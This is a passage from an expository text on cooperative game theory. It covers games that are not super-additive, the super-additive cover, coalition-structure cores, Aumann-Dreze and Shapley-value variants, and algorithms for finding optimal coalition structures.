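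If firms 1, 2 and 3 share firm 1's technology, each produces 2.5 and the price is 2.5. Firm 4 cannot cover its cost of 3 and leaves the market. The coalition earns 18.75. If firm 4 also gets the technology, each firm produces 2, the price falls to 2 and the four together earn only 16. Firms 1, 2 and 3 therefore earn more by keeping firm 4 out of the coalition.

| Firm | Shapley payoff in the coalition 123 | Shapley payoff with firm 4 included |
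|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.46 | 10.32 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.25 |
| 4 | – | 0.70 |

The rule that members must compete causes the loss. If all four could act as one firm, they would produce 5 in total and earn 25. They could also keep the 18.75 if firm 4 held a licence and agreed not to use it, but that agreement would restrict competition.

Ferrer and colleagues assume that the firms outside a coalition form a coalition of their own. Firm 1 earns 10.24 if nobody shares a technology but only 6.76 if the other three share firm 2's. The characteristic function therefore uses 6.76 as firm 1's stand-alone worth, whereas a partition function would record both figures.

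### When the grand coalition loses money

The three traders earn 3 each alone, 4 as a pair and 6 all together. If v is fixed at these values, the surplus from cooperating is −3, because the traders would earn 9 in total separately. The game therefore has no imputations, so its core is empty and it has no kernel or nucleolus.

The Shapley value still exists, but it gives each trader 1 less than they would earn alone. A trader adds 3 when arriving first, 1 when arriving second and 2 when arriving last, so each trader's Shapley value is the average, 2.

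The game's core is empty because the three traders earn 9 separately, which is more than v(N) = 6. The game still passes the short test for a non-empty core in super-additive games with three players, because the pairs earn 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, exactly twice v(N). The test leaves out partitions of the players, which is safe only if no partition earns more than v(N).

The core is empty whenever the groups in some partition together earn more than v(N), because a core division would have to give each group at least its worth. This can happen even if imputations exist. The transport example of Béal and colleagues has a positive surplus, but the groups in one partition together earn more than the grand coalition.

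### Results that survive under weaker conditions

A game that is not super-additive may still be zero-monotonic, which means that each newcomer adds at least their stand-alone worth, or cohesive, which means that no partition earns more than the grand coalition. Each condition preserves different results:

| Result | Zero-monotonic, not super-additive | Cohesive, not super-additive | None of the three |
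|---|---|---|---|
| After any merger, the members can divide their earnings so that nobody loses | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A population monotonic scheme exists | Never | Never | Never |
| Imputations exist | Always | Always | Not always |
| If the surplus is zero, no coalition gains by cooperating | Always | Always | Not always |
| The Shapley value gives every player at least their stand-alone worth | Always | Not always | Not always |
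| No partition earns more than v(N) | Not always | Always | Fails |
| The core is non-empty | Only if also cohesive, and not always then | Not always | Never |

The results in the top two rows both require super-additivity, so neither applies if even one merger loses value.

For imputations and zero surpluses, everything follows from one inequality. Take any coalition S and let the outsiders join one at a time. In a zero-monotonic game, each adds at least their stand-alone worth, so

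v(N) ≥ v(S) + the sum of v({i}) over the players outside S.

A cohesive game satisfies the same inequality, because S and the outsiders, each on their own, form a partition of the players. Applied to a single player, the inequality implies that the surplus is not negative, so imputations exist. If the surplus is zero, the inequality also implies that no coalition S earns more than its members would earn alone.

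In a zero-monotonic game, a coalition S also earns at least the total its members would earn alone, so a zero surplus makes the game additive. In a cohesive game, S may earn less than that total. For example, if three players each earn 0 alone, any pair earns −1 and all three together earn 0, the game is cohesive and has a zero surplus, but it is not additive.

If a game is cohesive but not super-additive, the Shapley value can give a player less than they could earn alone, even when the core is not empty. Suppose that three players earn 3 each alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 12 together, player 3 and either one of them earn only 3 in total, and all three earn 15. The game is cohesive because no partition of the players earns more than 15, and the core contains (6, 6, 3). But player 3 adds 3 when arriving first or last and nothing when arriving second, so the Shapley value is (6.5, 6.5, 2), which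 gives player 3 less than the 3 they earn alone.

Zero-monotonicity prevents this and keeps the prenucleolus equal to the nucleolus, but it does not make the grand coalition efficient. In the four-player prize game, two separate pairs earn more in total than all four players earn as one coalition, so the core is empty.

For three players, the short test for a non-empty core works in every cohesive game, because the test leaves out only partitions and cohesiveness covers those. With four or more players, the test also leaves out some collections that cohesiveness does not cover. For example, the coalitions 12, 13, 23 and 4 are balanced with weights 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The test leaves this collection out because some of its coalitions, such as 12 and 4, have no member in common. Cohesiveness does not cover it because it is not a partition, so it needs a separate check.

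Other results do not depend on super-additivity. The Shapley value and the prenucleolus always exist, the Bondareva-Shapley theorem holds if one checks all the balanced weights, and Huberman's theorem on essential coalitions holds whenever the core is not empty.

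## Analysing games that are not super-additive

Suppose that four people each earn nothing alone, any two of them earn 6, any three earn 7 and all four earn 8. Newcomers never reduce a group's earnings, so the game is zero-monotonic. But it is not super-additive, because two pairs earn 12 in total and only 8 if they merge. The four can divide themselves into groups in 15 ways:

| Groups | Number of ways | Total earnings |
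|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | 8 |
| Three and one | 4 | 7 |
| Two pairs | 3 | 12 |
| One pair and two alone | 6 | 6 |
| All alone | 1 | 0 |

The usual solutions divide v(N) = 8 among all four players. The Shapley value and the nucleolus give each player 2, although any two players could leave and take 3 each. The core is empty because two separate pairs would need at least 12 in total, which is more than the 8 available. These answers suit people who have to work together. When people can choose their groups, theorists change the characteristic function, fix the groups before dividing anything, or adapt the Shapley value.

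### The super-additive cover

The super-additive cover of a game gives each coalition the most it can earn by splitting into separate groups, or by staying whole if that is better:

v̂(S) = the highest value of Σ v(T) over all partitions of S into groups T.

In the example, a single player still has worth 0 and a pair 6. A three-player coalition still has worth 7, because a pair and a single player have a total worth of only 6. Only the grand coalition's worth changes, from 8 to 12, because it can split into two pairs worth 6 each.

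The cover is always super-additive. If S and T have no member in common, the best partition of S and the best partition of T together form a partition of S ∪ T. This combined partition earns v̂(S) + v̂(T), so v̂(S ∪ T) is at least that much. Aumann and Dreze add that the cover is the smallest super-additive game in which no coalition earns less than it does in v. If v is already super-additive, the cover is v itself.

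The cover of the four-player game has exactly one core division. The payoffs add up to 12 and each pair must get at least 6, so each pair gets exactly 6. Players 1 and 2 together get as much as players 1 and 3 together, so players 2 and 3 get the same amount. The same comparison works for any two players, so everyone gets 3.

### When the cover is a fair description

Using the cover assumes that people who cooperate may agree to work apart and still share what they earn. In an example from Béal and colleagues, three buyers need 1, 2 and 3 units of a good, and a plant that makes q units costs 3q²/20 + 2q + 2. One plant for all three costs 19.4. If buyers 1 and 2 use one plant and buyer 3 uses another, each plant costs 9.35, for a total of 18.7. The three buyers can clearly agree to run two plants and share the total cost.

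In other cases, whatever prevents a merger may also prevent the payments. A competition law that forbids two pairs of firms to merge would probably forbid them to pool their profits too. In *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2014) allow payments within coalitions but not between them, following Aumann and Dreze's argument that people may form separate groups because they cannot work together and share the proceeds. For the two farmers who work less hard when they share a harvest, the cover is correct if they pay each other fixed sums, but not if the payments depend on the harvest.

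The super-additive cover also adds worths as if all the groups could earn them at once. In the four-player prize game, any two players can claim the single prize of 1, so v̂(N) is 2 even though only one prize exists. The Cournot market has the same problem if the modeller assumes that outsiders always merge. Such games need a partition function.

The cover is sometimes the more natural game to start from. *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2015) studies networks in which each player owns a link, and a coalition earns 1 if its links contain a path from a source to a destination. Suppose two links lead from the source to a junction and two more lead from the junction to the destination. All four owners together earn 1, but they can split into two pairs that each earn 1, so the core is empty. In the cover, a coalition earns the number of separate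 paths it can form. The four owners therefore earn 2, and the game is the same as the market with two left and two right gloves.

Fang and colleagues show that the cover of such a game always has a non-empty core. One core division pays 1 to the owner of each link in the smallest set of links whose removal would block every path. Every path includes at least one of these links, so the owners of any path together get at least 1. By a standard theorem on network flows, the set has as many links as the network has separate paths, so the payments add up to v̂(N).

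### Fixing the groups in advance

Aumann and Dreze take a coalition structure as given and ask how each group should divide what it earns. Let the groups be B₁, …, Bₚ. A division x is in the core for this structure if

x(Bₖ) = v(Bₖ) for every group Bₖ, and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

Groups cannot transfer payoff to one another, but the second condition applies to every coalition, including those with members from several groups. Players can therefore use outside offers when they bargain within their group.

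In the example, suppose the players form the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and each group divides 6. Players 1 and 3 could also earn 6 together, as could players 2 and 4, so in a core division each of these pairs must get at least 6. The total is 12, so each pair gets exactly 6. The same holds for the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3}, so the only core division is again (3, 3, 3, 3).

Aumann and Dreze proved that if the core for a coalition structure is non-empty, it equals the core of the super-additive cover. The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* add that the core for a structure is non-empty exactly when the cover has a non-empty core and the structure earns v̂(N), the highest total of any partition.

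The proof starts with a division x in the core for the structure. When a coalition S is split in the way that earns the most, x gives each part at least its own worth, so x(S) ≥ v̂(S) for every S. In particular, x(N) ≥ v̂(N). But x(N) is the total that the structure's groups earn, which cannot exceed v̂(N), so the two are equal. The structure therefore earns the highest possible total, and x is in the core of the cover.

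For the other direction, let x be in the core of the cover and let the groups' worths sum to v̂(N). Every coalition S gets at least v̂(S), which is at least v(S), so each group gets at least its own worth. The groups' payoffs also sum to v̂(N), so each group gets exactly its worth. Therefore x is in the core for the structure.

The cover lets groups pay one another, but the theorem implies that a core division never requires them to. A modeller interested only in the core can therefore use the cover even where the law forbids such payments, provided the groups can earn their worths at the same time.

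It also follows that all the best structures have the same core. The transport game of Béal and colleagues has two best structures. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 3, 0 and 2 alone, 5 as the pair 12, 3 as the pair 13, 4 as the pair 23, and 6 all together. They earn a total of 7 if either player 1 or player 3 works alone and the other two work as a pair. In both cases the only core division is (3, 2, 2).

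If a structure earns less than v̂(N), its core is empty. Other solutions may still apply, as in Aumann and Dreze's example of academics who stay in their own country although they could earn more abroad. Suppose two professors could earn 100 and 80 abroad, while their country has 140 to pay them. The nucleolus for this structure deducts the same amount, 20, from each foreign salary, so they get 80 and 60. This assumes that what each could earn abroad does not depend on whether the other also leaves.

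Choosing the best structure does not guarantee a non-empty core either. In Maschler's game, where any pair earns 8 and all three players together earn 9, the cover is the game itself and its core is empty. This is partly because each player can belong to only one group. Chalkiadakis and colleagues let players divide their time among several coalitions, as a construction company might put 75% of its resources into a hospital and the rest into a university campus. If a pair earned half as much in half a day, Maschler's players could actually work the timetable used to test for a core, with each of the three pairs working together for half a day. They would earn 12 in total and take 4 each, and no pair could do better by leaving.

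### Equal pay for players in different groups

Two players are substitutes if each would add the same amount to any coalition that contains neither of them. Aumann and Dreze prove that substitutes in different groups get the same payoff in the core for a structure. If player i's group replaced i with a substitute j from another group, it would earn as much as before. So if j's payoff were lower than i's, the group could make the exchange and have money left over, which the core rules out.

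Suppose universities A and B each employ a game theorist, gaining 10 and 8 respectively, and university C has none but would gain 5 from employing one. In the core, both game theorists earn the same salary, which is between 5 and 8. If it were above 8, university B would do better without a game theorist, and if it were below 5, university C would hire one of them.

Substitutes in the same group may get different payoffs. If two identical players can earn 1 only by working together, the core contains every division of the 1 in which neither player gets a negative payoff.

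### The Aumann–Dreze value

Aumann and Dreze also extended the Shapley value to coalition structures. They kept Shapley's requirements, except that each group must divide exactly its own worth and equal treatment applies only to players in the same group. The only rule that meets these requirements gives each player their Shapley value in the subgame for their own group. Later writers call it the Aumann–Dreze value.

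In the four-player example, the Aumann–Dreze value gives both members of each pair 3, the same as the core. But it ignores what players could do outside their group, which makes a large difference in the glove game. If L1 and R form a pair and L2 remains alone, the Aumann–Dreze value gives L1 and R 1/2 each. The core gives R all of the 1, because R could instead sell with L2, who gets nothing alone.

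Aumann and Dreze describe these outside options with an auxiliary game. Within a group, a coalition S is worth the most it could earn by hiring outsiders at their current payoffs:

v*(S) = the highest value of v(S ∪ T) − x(T) over all sets T of outsiders, including the empty set.

The group as a whole keeps its original worth. For the pair L1 and R, R alone is worth 1, because R can hire L2 for nothing, and L1 alone is worth 0. In the four-player example, player 1 could hire player 3 for 3 and keep 3, and player 2 could do the same with player 4. Players 1 and 2 therefore have nothing to bargain over, because they have 6 to divide and each could get 3 elsewhere.

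A voting game shows how the solutions differ when the core is empty. Players 1, 2 and 3 have one vote each, player 4 has two, and any coalition with at least three votes earns 1. Suppose that players 2, 3 and 4 govern together. Within this group, player 4 can form a majority with either partner, but players 2 and 3 need player 4 to form one. The Aumann–Dreze value gives player 4 a payoff of 2/3 and the partners 1/6 each. But players 2 and 3 could also form a majority with player 1, who currently gets nothing, and so could player 4. Players 2 and 3 together can therefore claim the whole 1, as can player 4, so the core for this structure is empty. The nucleolus for the structure splits the 1 equally between player 4 and the two partners, giving player 4 1/2 and the partners 1/4 each.

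Whether a value should count outside options depends on when bargaining takes place. Magaña and Carreras (2018), in *Coalition formation and stability*, explain that the Aumann–Dreze value suits players who stop bargaining once they have formed their groups, while the Owen value suits groups that form only to bargain with one another over what everyone can earn together. A value that ignores outside options is easier to defend if players cannot leave their group later.

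Magaña and Carreras also use the Shapley value to predict which groups will form. Each player names a coalition, which forms only if all its members name it, and the members then share its worth according to their Shapley values. In the four-player example, a player gets 3 in a pair, 7/3 in a group of three and 2 in the grand coalition, so everyone prefers a pair, and two pairs are stable. The three builders can all work together under this rule because none of them gets more in a pair, but they split up in the bargaining model of Chatterjee and colleagues. Agreeing on a sharing rule in advance can therefore change which groups form.

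However, some games have no stable coalition structure. Magaña and Carreras report a four-player example from Tutić in which no structure is stable under the Aumann–Dreze value or under Wiese's variant, which takes outside options into account. Casajus found another variant under which every game has a stable structure.

### Two ways to adapt the Shapley value

Fixing the groups is awkward when the players can earn the same total under several structures. In the transport game, the Aumann–Dreze value gives player 1 a payoff of 3 if player 1 works alone and 4 if player 3 does, although the three players earn 7 in both cases. Béal and colleagues therefore look for rules that divide v̂(N) without choosing a structure. They call this requirement cohesive efficiency and study two variants of the Shapley value that meet it.

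The superadditive Shapley value is the Shapley value of the cover. The efficient egalitarian Shapley value is the Shapley value of a game in which only the grand coalition's worth rises to v̂(N). In effect, it pays each player the ordinary Shapley value plus an equal share of the extra amount:

φᵢ(v) + [v̂(N) − v(N)] / n.

In the four-player example, the cover raises only v(N), so both variants give each player 3. The variants differ in the transport game, where the cover also raises the worth of players 1 and 3 as a pair from 3 to 5, because they earn more separately.

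| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 8/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 6 |
| Superadditive Shapley value | 10/3 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 7 |
| Efficient egalitarian Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Aumann–Dreze value, player 1 alone | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Aumann–Dreze value, player 3 alone | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Under the superadditive value, player 2 adds only 2, instead of 4, to the pair {1, 3}, and so gets less. This value also requires payments between groups. If player 1 works alone and earns 3, the other two must pay player 1 another 1/3. The egalitarian value happens to be the core division in this game and requires no such payment.

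The egalitarian value does worse in other games. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 3 each alone and 4 together, while player 3 adds nothing to any coalition. The players earn the most, 6, if players 1 and 2 work apart. The superadditive value gives (3, 3, 0). The egalitarian value starts from (2, 2, 0) and divides the extra 2 equally, which gives (8/3, 8/3, 2/3). Players 1 and 2 each get less than they could earn alone, and player 3 gets 2/3 despite contributing nothing. The superadditive value always gives players at least their stand-alone worths and gives nothing to players who add nothing.

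The superadditive value equals the ordinary Shapley value on every super-additive game. The egalitarian value equals the ordinary Shapley value if and only if the game is cohesive, a weaker condition. In the previous section's cohesive game, player 3 earns 3 alone, but the ordinary Shapley value is (6.5, 6.5, 2). The egalitarian value gives the same division, while the superadditive value gives (6, 6, 3). Among all rules that divide v̂(N), the egalitarian value is closest to the ordinary Shapley value, measured by the sum of squared differences.

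No rule can divide v̂(N) and keep all of Shapley's original requirements, because cohesive efficiency conflicts with additivity. For example, two players each earn nothing alone, but as a pair they earn 1 in one game and lose 1 in another. Cohesive efficiency requires their payoffs to total 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, where they stay apart. In the sum of the two games every coalition is worth 0, so cohesive efficiency requires a total of 0, but additivity requires 1.

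Roger Myerson's balanced contributions condition requires that player i would lose as much if j left the game as j would lose if i left. The superadditive Shapley value meets this condition, like the Shapley value itself, and Béal and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that does so and always divides v̂(N). If smaller coalitions can also split up, the superadditive Shapley value is a more consistent choice than the egalitarian value, because it counts what those coalitions could earn by splitting. The egalitarian value assumes that only the grand coalition can split, which is hard to justify unless the modeller cannot work out the rest of the superadditive cover.

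### Finding the best partition

All these methods depend on v̂(N), but finding it by listing every partition soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows. A set of ten players has 115,975 partitions. A set of twenty has 51,724,158,235,372, as Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2014) note in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*. A computer checking a million partitions a second would need more than a year and a half to get through them.

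A method that Yeh published in 1986 avoids the list by working upwards from small coalitions. For each coalition S, it compares v(S) with every way of splitting S in two:

v̂(S) = the larger of v(S) and the highest v̂(T) + v̂(S∖T).

Splits into three or more groups need no separate check, because the earlier steps have already found the best way to divide each half. In the four-player example, the calculation runs as follows:

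1. Each single player has worth 0.
2. A pair earns 6 together and 0 apart, so it stays whole.
3. Three players earn 7 together and 6 as a pair and a single player, so they stay whole.
4. All four earn 8 together, 7 as three and one, and 12 as two pairs, so they split into pairs.

Each comparison matches one inequality in the definition of super-additivity, so the number of comparisons grows roughly as 3ⁿ. Four players need 25 comparisons, more than their 15 partitions, but ten players need only 28,501, fewer than their partitions. Twenty players need about 1.7 billion, which takes about half an hour at a million comparisons a second. The calculation also gives the entire cover and tests whether the game is super-additive, since v̂ equals v exactly when no split of a coalition is worth more than the coalition itself.

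The input is also long. Thirty players have more than a billion coalitions, and if nothing is known about the game, a search that skips any of them might miss the best partition. According to *GRASP for the Coalition Structure Formation Problem* (2010), a search can still get within a factor of n of the best total by checking only the grand coalition and its splits into two groups. If no worth is negative, this is because the best partition has at most n groups, so its most valuable group earns at least 1/n of the total, and one of the checked partitions contains that group. With ten players, this means checking 512 partitions to guarantee only a tenth of the best total.

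Rahwan and colleagues' program searches more selectively by sorting partitions by the sizes of their groups. For two groups of two, the total can be at most twice the highest worth of any pair. The program can skip any combination of sizes whose upper limit is below the best total found so far. In the four-player example, the limits are the totals in the opening table, so it can skip every combination except two pairs. In tests with 27 players, the program took 0.175% as long as an improved version of Yeh's method. It can also stop early and report how far its answer might be from the best.

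Later programs combine the two approaches. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024) lists three such hybrids, ODP-IP, ODSS and BOSS, as the fastest exact algorithms up to that point. The newest is SEFAR, which Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*. It computes in advance which coalition sizes it needs to split. With four players, it does not need to split coalitions of three, because splitting the grand coalition and then the pairs produces every other partition.

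With 22 players, SEFAR took at most 7.9 seconds, compared with 24.7 seconds for the improved version of Yeh's method. Some of the gain may come from running several searches in parallel. SEFAR was at least as fast as ODP-IP and BOSS on most kinds of randomly generated games, but ODP-IP was faster on one kind. In the worst case, SEFAR needs about 3ⁿ steps. Because it skips some coalitions, it finds v̂(N) but not necessarily the whole cover. v̂(N) is enough for the core and the egalitarian Shapley value, but not for the superadditive Shapley value.

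Exact methods reach their limit at 30 to 40 players. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) proposes SALDAE, a program for games with hundreds or thousands of players. It repeatedly splits and merges groups, and whenever it finds a better partition, it also tries partitions that lie between the new one and the previous best. In tests with up to 20 players, it found the best partition in 91% of games of one random type, while two other programs found it in 7% and 5%. For larger games, nobody knows how close its answers come to the best.

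Majumdar (2025), in *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time*, gives a guarantee for large games, but only under a special random model. In this model, each of several separate teams produces a fixed gain for any coalition that contains the whole team, and random noise is added to every coalition's worth. Without the noise, the game is super-additive, and the grand coalition earns all the gains because it contains every team, so there is no need to search for a partition. The result is therefore of little use for games in which merging coalitions lowers their total worth.

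### Testing for a core

Once v̂(N) is known, one can test whether any structure has a non-empty core by comparing v̂(N) with the smallest total payout that gives every coalition at least its worth. If the two are equal, every best structure has a non-empty core, and if the smallest payout is higher, no structure has one. In the four-player example, both are 12.

Finding this payout takes longer as the number of coalitions grows, and a short description of the game does not always help. If a modeller lists only the essential coalitions, the list describes a cover, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the test is then NP-complete. Their proof uses a game to encode the known problem of whether a set of people can be divided exactly into trios from a given list.

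In the six-person case, each listed trio earns 3. Two more players, x and y, earn 12 as a pair, and the six people together with either x or y also earn 12. If two listed trios divide the six exactly, the six earn 6 and all eight players earn 18. Paying the six people 1 each and x and y 6 each then gives every coalition at least what it can earn.

If no two listed trios divide the six, the six earn at most 3, and all eight players earn at most 15. But a core allocation must give at least 12 to each of three coalitions: the pair xy, the six with x, and the six with y. Each player belongs to exactly two of these coalitions, so the players must receive at least half of 36, which is 18, in total. This is more than the 15 they can earn, so the core is empty. A fast way to test whether such games have a non-empty core would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a fast general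 method for the puzzle.
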